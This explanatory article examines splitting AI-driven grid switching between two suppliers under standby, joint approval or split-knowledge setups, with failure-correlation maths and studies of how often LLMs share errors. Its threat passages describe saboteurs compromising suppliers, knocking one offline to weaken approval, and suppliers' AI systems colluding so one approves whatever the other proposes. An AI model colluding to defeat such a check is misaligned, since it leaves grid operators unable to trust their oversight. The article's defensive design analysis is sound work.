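# Splitting a safety-critical function between two AI suppliers: what it protects against and what defeats it

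## What does it mean to split a safety-critical function between two AI suppliers?

A function is safety-critical when its failure can injure people, wreck equipment or cut off a service people depend on. Organisations have begun to use AI for parts of such functions, often buying it from an outside company (a supplier). A buyer with only one supplier is vulnerable if that company has an outage, ships a faulty model, is hacked or refuses to continue the service. Splitting the function between two suppliers may reduce this risk. How much it helps depends on how the buyer connects the two and whether the same problem can affect both.

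At a company that runs a high-voltage electricity grid, for example, control-room engineers open and close transmission lines to relieve an overload, isolate a fault or let a crew work safely. Opening a line pushes its power onto the remaining lines, so a bad switching instruction can damage equipment or black out a region.

AI is starting to take on parts of this work. The Swiss grid operator, Swissgrid, has a tool that automatically selects and activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance, while engineers regularly check the results (Swissgrid, 2026). California's grid operator is testing a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance (California ISO, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*). Researchers have gone further with designs such as Grid-Agent, described in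 *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), in which one AI agent plans a remedy when the grid breaches its operating limits and a second validates the plan. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes the same shift, from models that forecast and optimise to agents that interpret a request, run the engineering software and coordinate the steps.

The evidence on switching itself comes from simulation. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, studied the case where a utility cuts power to some lines in dangerous fire weather and the operator must quickly decide whether opening a few more would help. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to name up to three further lines to open on a 186-line test grid. Ordinary software then checked that each plan had the right format,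 used only available lines and kept to the limit of three. A full power-flow calculation tested whether the grid could run in the resulting state. That calculation failed in half of the scenarios without the extra training and in fewer than one in ten with it. The model dates from April 2025, so the failure rates are a poor guide to newer models, but the division of labour between a proposer and a checker applies to them too.

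### Three arrangements

Suppose the grid operator uses AI to propose switching instructions and to check them. An engineer supervises, but in an emergency she cannot recompute every plan. The operator has contracts with two suppliers, A and B, and can connect their systems in three ways.

Under standby, A's system does the whole job and B's takes over when A's stops. Under joint approval, an instruction goes to the switches only if both systems approve it. Under split knowledge, each supplier sees only part of the grid data, so neither alone can reconstruct or misuse it.

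The choice depends on which risks concern the operator. These include an outage, when a supplier's service stops; an honest error, when an instruction is unintentionally wrong; and sabotage, when an instruction is deliberately harmful. Data theft is also a risk, because a detailed model of the grid would show an attacker where to strike.

| | Standby | Joint approval | Split knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
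| Outage | Better: B takes over | Worse: a stoppage at either supplier blocks switching | Worse: the job needs both halves |
| Honest error | No help unless something detects the error | Better for wrong instructions, worse for missing ones | Worse: each system works from less data |
| Sabotage | No help, and one more company to corrupt | Better for harmful instructions, but either supplier can block a remedy | Some help: a saboteur at one supplier cannot easily choose a target |
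| Data theft | Worse: two companies hold the data | Worse: two companies hold the data | Better: each theft yields a fragment |

Standby protects against failures that the control room can see. When A's servers stop answering, the engineer notices within seconds and switches to B. But a wrong plan that looks plausible gives the engineer no reason to switch. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, described the same weakness in recovery blocks, a technique that tests a main program's output and runs a spare program if the test fails. If the test misses an error, the error passes through and the spare never runs. Sabotage passes through in the same way. Standby may even make sabotage slightly easier, because either supplier could be in charge at some hour, and someone who has corrupted B need only wait for an outage at A, or cause one. B must also hold a current copy of the grid data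 all year so that it is ready at any moment, even though the control room may need it only for an afternoon.

With joint approval, B's system checks each plan from A's before it is carried out. This stops a harmful plan, whether it came from a mistake or an intruder, provided that B's system does not have the same defect. It can also block good plans, because a stoppage at either company or a false alarm from either system halts switching. Some industries can tolerate this because they have a safe state (a railway signal can go to red and the trains stop). A grid often has none. Chehade and Zhu's software did nothing when no plan passed its checks, but on a real grid doing nothing lets an overloaded line keep heating. Under joint approval, a saboteur who controls only one supplier can no longer open a line, but he can veto every remedy during a storm.

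An operator could relax this by letting one system act alone whenever the other is down. That restores the benefit of a standby, but it also gives an attacker who has corrupted A a reason to knock B offline first.

Split knowledge is the least familiar of the three and the hardest to apply to a grid. Chehade and Zhu gave their model a short text summary that listed groups of lines and marked those already out of service, but left out the network's numerical details. Their experiment shows that a system can make useful proposals from a partial view, though secrecy was not their purpose. The operator could apply this by giving supplier A the layout of the lines, and supplier B the demand forecasts and the list of hospitals and waterworks, all under code numbers. Supplier B would rank which districts must keep their power. The operator's own software would hold the key that joins the two sets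 of data and run the power-flow calculation. A thief at A would get an unlabelled wiring diagram, and a thief at B would get a list of important customers without knowing which lines feed them.

Code numbers alone would not hide the layout for long, because anyone can photograph transmission lines from the air. The software that joins the halves also becomes the main target for attack. A more serious problem is that split knowledge conflicts with joint approval. B's system can check A's plan properly only if it has the data behind that plan, which split knowledge withholds. An operator who wants protection from both errors and theft has to decide, for each piece of data, which protection matters more.

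### Detecting a disagreement and settling it

Suppose that A's system proposes to open line 135 and B's system rejects the plan. The operator now knows that at least one of the two is wrong, but not which, because the outputs would be the same in either case. Avizienis therefore treats a pair of program versions as a special case. Two versions can detect a disagreement but cannot determine a consensus, so the system must either shut down safely or call on some further recovery step.

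With a third supplier, the operator can always settle a disagreement by majority vote. If C's system also rejects the plan, the vote is two to one against it. Following the majority is reliable only if the systems seldom make the same mistake. When a majority shares an error, as Avizienis points out, the recovery procedure goes wrong too, and the outvoted system may be the one that was right.

CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, offers three rules for combining several models: take the majority decision, accept only identical results, or let a human operator review the outputs and decide. With two suppliers, the first two rules are the same, because a majority of two is both of them. The remaining options are joint approval, where both models must agree, and a decision by the engineer. She can also use a check that involves no language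 model, such as the power-flow calculation. That would show whether the grid can run with line 135 open, but not whether a maintenance crew is relying on the line to stay as it is or whether the request to open it was genuine.

Disagreement is also harder to define than it seems. The software that Avizienis describes allowed numbers to differ within a set range and ignored cosmetic differences such as extra spaces. Switching plans are harder to compare. One system may propose opening lines 12 and 40, the other lines 12 and 41, and both plans may be safe. A rule that accepts only identical results would reject both. Asking B's system to judge A's plan instead of producing its own avoids this problem, but B's system then starts from A's plan and may never find a better one.

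Comparing the two systems gives a warning only when they differ, so it misses any mistake they both make. *Scaling Sameness*, Gradient Institute's explainer on groups of AI agents, points out that an error every system shares can look exactly like genuine agreement. A plan that both suppliers wrongly approve looks better to the engineer than one that a single supplier wrongly approves, so in that case the second supplier makes her more confident without making her any safer.

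### From N-version programming to AI procurement

The idea of having separate people do the same work to guard against shared mistakes is older than electronic computers. In 1834, Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that "separate and independent computers" (people, at the time) carry out the same computation, preferably by different methods. The software version began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975, and Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis presented it as N-version programming in 1977. Several teams each write a program to the same specification without contact with one another, and a supervising program compares the results. An identical spare protects a computer against random breakdown of its parts, but a copy of a program contains the same bugs as the original. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that independent effort would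 greatly reduce the chance of identical faults. By 1990, aircraft makers had put diverse hardware and software into the flight controls of the Boeing 737-300 and of Airbus airliners.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, applied the idea to procurement by proposing that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 2026), the War Department announced deals with eight AI companies, partly to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one seller. Forethought wants rival systems to monitor each other, which is close to joint approval, whereas a buyer who fears lock-in mainly wants another supplier to switch to, which is closer to standby.

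### What "independently trusted" requires

Two suppliers are nominally independent if they are separate companies, even if they rely on the same things. To get the protection in the table, the operator must also be able to trust each supplier independently of the other. That requires separate grounds for trusting each one and no common cause, meaning no single event or weakness that makes both fail.

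Separate grounds means that the operator's reasons for trusting B would still stand if its reasons for trusting A turned out to be false. If one testing firm certifies both systems on the same set of switching scenarios, and the set contains no ice storm, both certificates rest on the same evidence and neither covers that case. The operator also lacks separate grounds if it trusts B's system mainly because its answers have always matched A's.

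The search for common causes also goes back to N-version programming. Avizienis wrote of "fault leak" links, through which the same mistake can get into supposedly separate programs, such as a casual conversation between teams, a flaw in a shared manual or the same faulty compiler. His method forbade direct contact between the teams. A coordinating group answered their questions in writing and kept the records so that investigators could trace a leak afterwards. The grid operator cannot impose such rules, because A and B had already built their models for thousands of other customers before it became one. It also cannot forbid them to hire each other's engineers or to learn from the same public text. Gradient Institute notes that models from different providers can share blind spots because their developers use similar data, architectures and techniques.

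The buyer can also cause both systems to fail in the same way. Avizienis warned that an ambiguity or omission in the specification makes otherwise independent teams more likely to introduce related faults. If the operator sends both suppliers an outdated figure for how much power line 135 can carry, both systems may approve the same dangerous plan, however different the two companies are.

A split can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. Suppliers with separate auditors may still run in one data centre, so the operator has separate grounds for trusting each system, but a common cause could make both fail. If the suppliers share only an auditor, both systems may be sound, but the operator's confidence in the pair is no better than its confidence in that one firm's work.

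Joint failure, in which both suppliers fail on the same case or at the same time, can therefore start with an ordinary mistake that they happen to share. It can also happen in five other ways. The most mundane is shared infrastructure. If both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, one breakdown there stops them both. Infiltration occurs when an outsider, an insider or a hidden owner secretly gains control of both companies or of their models. Coercion can happen openly, because a government with power over both suppliers can order them to stop serving the grid, change their systems or hand over the grid's data. Capture occurs when a regulator or auditor that vouches for both suppliers comes to serve their interests, or those of whoever controls its appointment. Collusion occurs when the suppliers, or their AI systems, coordinate to defeat the check, so that B's system approves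 whatever A's proposes.

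## How much does a second supplier help if failures are not independent?

A second supplier usually improves safety by much less than a buyer would expect if they assumed independent failures, because separate systems tend to fail on the same requests. If two systems each failed on one request in a hundred, and their failures were independent, they would fail together on one request in ten thousand, making the function a hundred times safer than with one supplier.

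Let p be the probability that a system fails on a request. Under joint approval, A's system fails when it proposes a harmful switching plan and B's fails when it would approve one, so harm follows only if both fail on the same request. Score each system 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not. Each score then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both systems fail, so the average of that product is the joint failure rate. Subtracting p² from it gives the covariance of the scores, and dividing the covariance by the variance gives the failure correlation, r. Rearranged, this becomes

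P(both fail) = p² + r·p·(1 − p)

If each system fails on 1% of requests (p = 1%) and their failures are uncorrelated (r = 0), both fail on 0.01% of requests. With r = 0.4, both fail on about 0.41%, so the second supplier makes harm about 2.5 times rarer instead of 100 times. A correlation of 0.4 is plausible, since *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports about that much between small models from four different families.

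| Failure correlation r | Both fail, if p = 1% | Gain over one system | Both fail, if p = 0.01% | Gain over one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100-fold | 0.000001% | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 50-fold | 0.0001% | 99-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9-fold | 0.001% | 10-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | 2.5-fold | 0.004% | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 1% | none | 0.01% | none |

When p is small, the p² term hardly matters, so joint failure is close to r·p and the gain from a second supplier is close to 1/r, however good the systems are. At r = 0.4, better models from both suppliers reduce the harm, but adding the second supplier still reduces failures by a factor of only about 2.5. Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would call negligible, reduces a ten-thousandfold gain to about a hundredfold.

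Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that B's system fails on a request where A's has failed. At p = 1% and r = 0.4, that chance is about 41%. Hardware engineers use a similar number, the β-factor, which is the probability that a failure in one component comes with a failure in the others from a common cause. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an earlier hardware study whose data gave β-factors between 0.07 and 0.4. In that study, a system needed two of its three components to work and could fail at most once in a thousand times. If failures were independent, each component could fail up to 1.8% of the time. With realistic common causes, each had to fail less than 0.5% of the time.

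### Why the correlation may change for rare errors

Begin and colleagues calculated their correlation from questions that the models often got wrong. One model, working alone, missed about three in ten. A grid operator cares about errors that happen once in ten thousand requests, and the correlation for such rare errors could be higher or lower.

Suppose that both systems fail together on 0.4% of requests, only A's fails on another 0.6%, and only B's fails on a different 0.6%. Each system then fails on 1% of requests, and r is about 0.39. Now suppose each supplier removes nine-tenths of the failures unique to its own system but none of the shared ones. Each system's failure rate drops to 0.46%, while joint failure stays at 0.4% and r rises to about 0.87. Both suppliers can truthfully report that they have more than halved their failures, but the operator is no safer under joint approval.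 If the suppliers had instead removed nine-tenths of the shared failures, joint failure would have fallen to 0.04% and r to about 0.06.

Littlewood raises the same worry about the β-factor. Methods that make components more reliable may miss the faults the components share, so the shared proportion could grow as the components improve, though he found little hard evidence either way. For this reason, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats testing as a trade-off that makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

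In two experiments on older software, the benefit of majority voting generally grew as single programs became more reliable in one and shrank in the other. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) compares the average failure rate of single programs with that of three programs under majority vote. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, voting cut failures 19-fold across all 27 programs and 92-fold once the fifteen worst were discarded, though the benefit dipped to sevenfold partway through the removals. In a later experiment, which ran 20 programs under six sensor conditions, the trend was roughly the reverse. Voting cut failures 64-fold in a condition where single programs failed about six times in a thousand, but only twofold where they failed about four times in a hundred thousand. Neither experiment was designed to study this question, so the trends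 may be accidents of the data. Still, they are enough to show that an operator cannot measure r on everyday errors and assume that it holds for the ones that cause blackouts.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

Systems from separate companies fail together partly because they share data and methods, but their failures would be somewhat correlated even without this sharing. In a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined a large population of programs that different teams might write for the same job. Some proportion of those programs would fail on each input, and later authors call that proportion the input's difficulty.

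Now pick two programs at random, with no contact between their authors. On any one input their failures are independent. If the input defeats 30% of programs, it defeats both of these with probability 30% × 30%, or 9%. But a user faces a stream of different inputs, so the joint failure rate is the average of the squared difficulties. An average of squares exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance:

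P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another, and the two sets are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, and neither affects the other, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Similarly, the failures of two programs are independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

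A gap of one percentage point becomes large when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose that 99% of switching requests are easy and no supplier's system ever fails on them. On each of the remaining 1%, perhaps those that arrive during an ice storm, half of the systems that suppliers might build fail. A single system then fails on 0.5% of requests. Two systems fail together on a quarter of the hard requests, or 0.25% of all requests, so the second supplier only halves the harm. If failures were independent, the figure would be 0.0025%, a hundred times lower. The variance of difficulty is 0.2475% and r is about 0.5, even though the suppliers have shared nothing.

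In this example, an operator who sees A's system fail can infer that the request was hard, so the chance that B's system also fails on it rises from 0.5% to 50%.

A third supplier does not solve the problem either. If all three must approve, joint failure halves again to 0.125%. If the operator follows the majority, three suppliers do no better than one, because at least two of the three systems still fail on a hard request half the time. Voting can also make things worse. If each hard request defeats 60% of systems, the majority is wrong on about 65% of those requests. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding more programs to such a vote makes it steadily worse.

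They also analyzed a milder case, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Five programs under majority vote then fail about 100 times less often than one, while a calculation that assumed independent failures would predict an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

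Two systems can fail together even when they make different mistakes. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes two inertial navigation programs with different faults in the part that identifies broken sensors. Both faults tended to show when a sensor's status changed, so the programs failed together. On a grid, the same could happen in the seconds after a line trips. A's system might misread which lines are live while B's uses an outdated load figure, and a harmful plan could get through both.

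The variance formula describes the average pair from a population, and a particular pair may do much better or much worse. An operator with two systems also cannot calculate the variance, because that would require running a great many independently built systems on the same requests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that one cannot multiply the failure rates of two programs to get the pair's failure rate and must measure how the pair performs. This warning matters more for AI suppliers, which are less likely to meet Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that the teams work separately and do not influence one another's mistakes.

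### Suppliers with different hard cases

An operator can improve its odds by choosing suppliers whose systems work in deliberately different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams build by different methods, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

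P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the requests that are hard for A's method are easier than average for B's, both will fail on the same request less often than if their failures were independent.

In the ice-storm example, suppose A's method and B's method each have their own set of hard requests, making up 1% of the total, and each fails on half of its set. If the two sets are the same, both systems fail on 0.25% of requests, as before. If half of A's hard requests are also hard for B, joint failure falls to 0.125%, and if the sets do not overlap, it falls to zero. To reach the 0.0025% that independence would give, only 1% of A's hard requests can also be hard for B. Partly different weaknesses therefore help, but with half the hard requests shared, joint failure is still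 50 times as frequent as it would be under independence.

Bishop reports negatively correlated failures in an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software for a nuclear reactor's protection system. Certain faults in one program could only change an output from a correct 0 to a 1, and the matching faults in another could only change it from a correct 1 to a 0, so one of the two programs was always right. A grid operator could look for the same property in how its suppliers' systems treat missing data. If supplier A's system treats a line with no status report as live and supplier B's treats it as dead, a lost report cannot cause both systems to make the same error.

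Counting on negative correlation between failures would be rash. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application and suspected that it might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They were more confident that different methods beat similar ones when the systems are equally reliable, because the worst outcome in Littlewood and Miller's model occurs when both methods have the same hard cases. Equal reliability matters because if B's system is much worse than A's, the pair can fail together more often than two systems built A's way, even if B's system is very different.

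For a buyer, then, the most useful fact about a second supplier is where its system is likely to fail. In Littlewood's hardware example, two manufacturers build the same component but test it differently, so each removes a different weakness. Likewise, if A's system is weak on ice storms, an operator might prefer a second supplier that has tested its system on ice storms to one with a slightly better average score.

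### When someone takes control of both suppliers

The formulas so far describe accidental errors, which occur on some requests and not others. A compromise lasts, and someone who controls a supplier's system can make it fail on every request they choose.

Let c be the probability that, within a year, a common cause puts both suppliers in an attacker's hands, for instance through a flaw in software that both use. If that does not happen, let each supplier fall separately with probability q. Then

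P(both compromised) = c + (1 − c)·q²

Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 2% chance a year of failing on its own (q) and that a common cause has a 0.5% chance of taking down both (c). A single supplier then fails with a probability of about 2.5% a year, and both fail with a probability of about 0.54%. Without the common cause, the second figure would be 0.04%. If both suppliers improve their security enough to halve q to 1%, the risk of losing both only falls to 0.51%. Adding a third supplier would bring the risk of losing all of them down to about 0.5%. Reducing the separate risks cannot bring the total below c, so c is worth estimating before the operator pays for anything else.

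With the same figures, adding a second supplier also raises the chance that an intruder controls at least one supplier from 2.5% to about 4.4%. Under joint approval, controlling one is enough to block switching.

Even this calculation assumes that compromise happens by chance. A criminal group that happens to break into A may never bother with B, and q² is then a reasonable estimate. A saboteur who wants to open a line under joint approval knows that he must compromise both. Once he has A, he will keep working on B until he succeeds, gives up or runs out of money. The cost of compromising both suppliers is therefore a better measure of the protection against him than the probability.

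Suppose it costs him $3 million to corrupt A, $2 million to corrupt B and $4 million to corrupt something they share. If the operator uses only A, he pays $3 million. Under joint approval he can break both suppliers for $5 million or the shared part for $4 million, and he will take the cheaper route:

Cost of attack = the smaller of (cost of A + cost of B) and (cost of what they share)

Adding the second supplier has raised the attacker's costs by $1 million. If the shared part had cost only $1 million to break, the attack would have cost $1 million both before and after the operator hired B, and better security at either company would make no difference to the attacker. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to start afresh with B. If the method that worked on A also works on B, attacking both suppliers may cost little more than attacking one.

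An attacker who can send requests to the control room may not need to break into either company, because he can look for requests that both systems get wrong. In the ice-storm example, the two systems fail together on only 0.25% of ordinary requests but on a quarter of the hard ones. Someone who sends only hard requests would need about four attempts on average to cause a joint failure. A low joint failure rate measured on everyday traffic therefore gives the operator little assurance against an attacker who chooses the requests.

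### The price of joint approval

Joint approval needs both systems to be running. If each is down 1% of the time and the outages are independent, both are up 98.01% of the time (99% × 99%). The control room can approve nothing for the other 1.99%, about 174 hours a year, compared with about 88 hours with a single supplier.

When the function needs both systems running, correlated failures reduce downtime because more of the outages overlap. At r = 0.4, at least one system is down about 1.6% of the time. When the second system is a standby, correlation increases downtime, because the function stops only when both systems are down. That would happen for less than an hour a year if outages were independent, but happens for about 36 hours a year at r = 0.4. Whether a shared data centre helps or hurts availability therefore depends on which arrangement the operator uses.

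A third supplier can restore most of the lost time, but it weakens protection against errors. If any two of three approvals are enough, and outages are independent, switching stops only 0.03% of the time. Bishop compares a pair that stops whenever its two programs disagree with three programs under majority vote. If each program has a 10% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both programs in the pair are faulty is 1%, while the chance that at least two of the three are faulty is 2.8%. The pair is safer where stopping is safe, but on a grid stopping is often unsafe.

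The other remedy is to let one system act alone while its partner is down. How much harm this adds from honest errors depends on how alike the systems are. Suppose again that each fails on 1% of requests and is down 1% of the time, with independent outages. If r = 0.4, strict joint approval lets harm through on about 0.40% of requests, and the relaxed rule on about 0.42%. The share of time when nothing can be approved falls from 1.99% to 0.01%. If the errors were independent, the relaxed rule would triple the harm, from about 0.01% to 0.03%. An operator with two similar systems thus gives up little protection against mistakes by relaxing the rule, because the second approval was not catching many of them. The comparison assumes that outages are no more likely when requests are hard, but a storm may well cause both outages and hard requests.

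The relaxed rule reduces protection more when the threat is sabotage. If the attacker can knock B offline for $100,000 instead of corrupting it for $2 million, the cost of opening a line falls from $4 million to $3.1 million.

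## Do AI models from different companies fail on different cases?

AI models from different companies fail on different cases only to a limited extent. They share far more failures than they would by chance, but fewer than repeated runs of a single model do. Researchers first saw this pattern in programs written by people.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs that people write separately also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar points whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those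 of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about seven in every ten thousand tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The number of shared failures varied widely between pairs, so two programs picked at random could have had many or none. One program failed 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed all of them too. But in 54 of the 90 cross-university pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs never failed the same test.

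Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. One program with this mistake failed 231 tests, and another failed 37 of those same tests. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were remarkably similar, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's idea of difficulty.

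Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections that the programmers were students on a class project, the method was casual, the testing was thin and the problem was small. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

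Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his own published method. They also pointed out that a later experiment at his university had counted identical faults in the programs' code, not the tests on which programs failed together. Faults that look unrelated can still make programs fail on the same test. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since run 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

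The critics could still have been right that a stricter development method would reduce shared failures, because nobody had compared methods in a controlled experiment. But their own later experiment gives a small reason for doubt. It found one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, and another among the five that testing uncovered afterwards. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the worry that testing removes separate faults faster than shared ones.

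### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them write, run and correct code. The researchers used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Each combination produced one program, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests.

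Of those 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. One very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the joint failures expected by chance. Without it, the expected number would fall to about 31, while the observed number would still be 429.

Almost all of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs compared that radius with the radius of the circle that passes through all three points. This works when the points form a compact triangle, but when they lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5, while the circle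 through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

Ron and colleagues' published counts match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests, two others shared ten failures, and one failed where no other program did. A program that fails on 419 tests in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the entry tests were unlikely to catch the mistake.

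Using different agent systems reduced shared failures a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems. The share of pairs with no overlap beyond chance rose from 12% to 32%. A different system usually meant a different company, though two of the five systems ran Google models.

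Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131. They take this as strong evidence that the technique is useful, but most of the gain comes from outvoting the one very poor program. The table shows the average failures per million tests with and without that program. The last row is calculated from the published counts, treating a pair as failing when both programs are wrong on the same test.

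| | All 48 programs | Without the worst program |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 387 | 173 |
| Majority vote of three | 131 | 123 |
| Joint approval by two | 57 | 53 |

Without the worst program, voting removes less than a third of the failures, because the vote is wrong whenever two of the three programs share the circle mistake. Joint approval does better, because the mistake gets through only when both programs have it. Joint failures are still far more common than they would be if the programs failed independently, which would give about 0.1 per million tests with all 48 programs. Joint approval would also have halted on about 660 tests per million where only one of the two programs was wrong.

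Almost no pair was close to the average of 57 shared failures. Of the 1,128 pairs, 974 never failed together, usually because at least one of the programs was flawless. Another 153 pairs failed together on the same 419 tests. In 120 of these, neither program had any other failures, so the second approval would have caught nothing. A buyer choosing two of these programs would have got either complete protection or very little, and 200 random tests would probably not have shown which.

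This was one small task, and each combination wrote only one program. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. All eleven programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests were flawless, so on this task choosing one good supplier mattered more than using two.

### Results from other tasks

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a wider range of problems. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. For each pair of solutions, the study compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one solution fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, chance would give one shared failure on average. On ordinary tests, about two-thirds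 of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. The excess was larger on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

Voting among three solutions raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% to 90%. That was 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently. Groups of solutions from different models achieved 44% of that possible improvement, compared with 27% for groups from a single model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so a buyer cannot get a second opinion just by rewording the instructions to the first system.

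Shared weaknesses can also be hard to see. On one problem, 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but the researchers read the code and traced most of the failures to the same faulty approach. A buyer who compared two such systems on a few dozen cases might conclude that they had different weaknesses.

No combination of models beat the strongest one. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, solved 98% of the problems alone, but the score fell to 97% when each answer was chosen by a vote among its solutions and those of GPT-4.1 mini. Voting lets weaker systems overrule a better one. If both systems must approve a plan, a weaker partner can block good plans, but the pair cannot let through more harmful plans than the stronger system would alone. Most of the twelve models were small or old even when the study appeared in July 2026, and the study left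 out the largest models, partly because of cost.

Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including newer systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of mathematics problems. The study, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, is a preprint by a single author at a company. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. The best model was wrong on 16.4%, so even an ideal partner would have failed on at least about a third of the problems the best model got wrong. Because only 17 problems defeated every model, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

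Chen also measured the failure correlation for pairs in a smaller pool of 15 models. On a mix of general tests, it averaged 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. The cross-company correlations are close to the 0.4 that Begin and colleagues reported for small models. If all these correlations also held for rare errors, adding a second model would make harm 1.9 to 2.5 times rarer if it came from the same company and 2.2 to 2.6 times rarer if it came from a different one.

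Using a different model at all made a bigger difference. Repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. On these figures, an operator concerned only with accidental errors could get most of the benefit from two different models sold by one company. The main reasons to use a second company would then be outages, sabotage and the other threats that can affect a whole supplier.

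The format of a test also affects how often models appear to fail together. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, there were ten that every model tested got wrong. With only four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually guess correctly. A switching plan has no list of options to choose from, so multiple-choice results probably make shared failure look rarer than it would be in a control room. However, a panel of five language models graded the open answers, and the graders may have had blind spots too.

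### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

If two systems are both wrong but give different answers, an operator who compares the answers would notice a problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this safeguard fails. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

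These percentages count only the cases where both models have already failed, so they are not failure correlations. They show how much an operator could gain by comparing full answers. In the earlier example, with p at 1% and r at 0.4, both systems fail on about 0.41% of requests. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 0.24% of requests get through unnoticed. The second supplier then makes harm about four times rarer, instead of 2.5 times. But comparing full answers also rejects safe plans that happen to differ.

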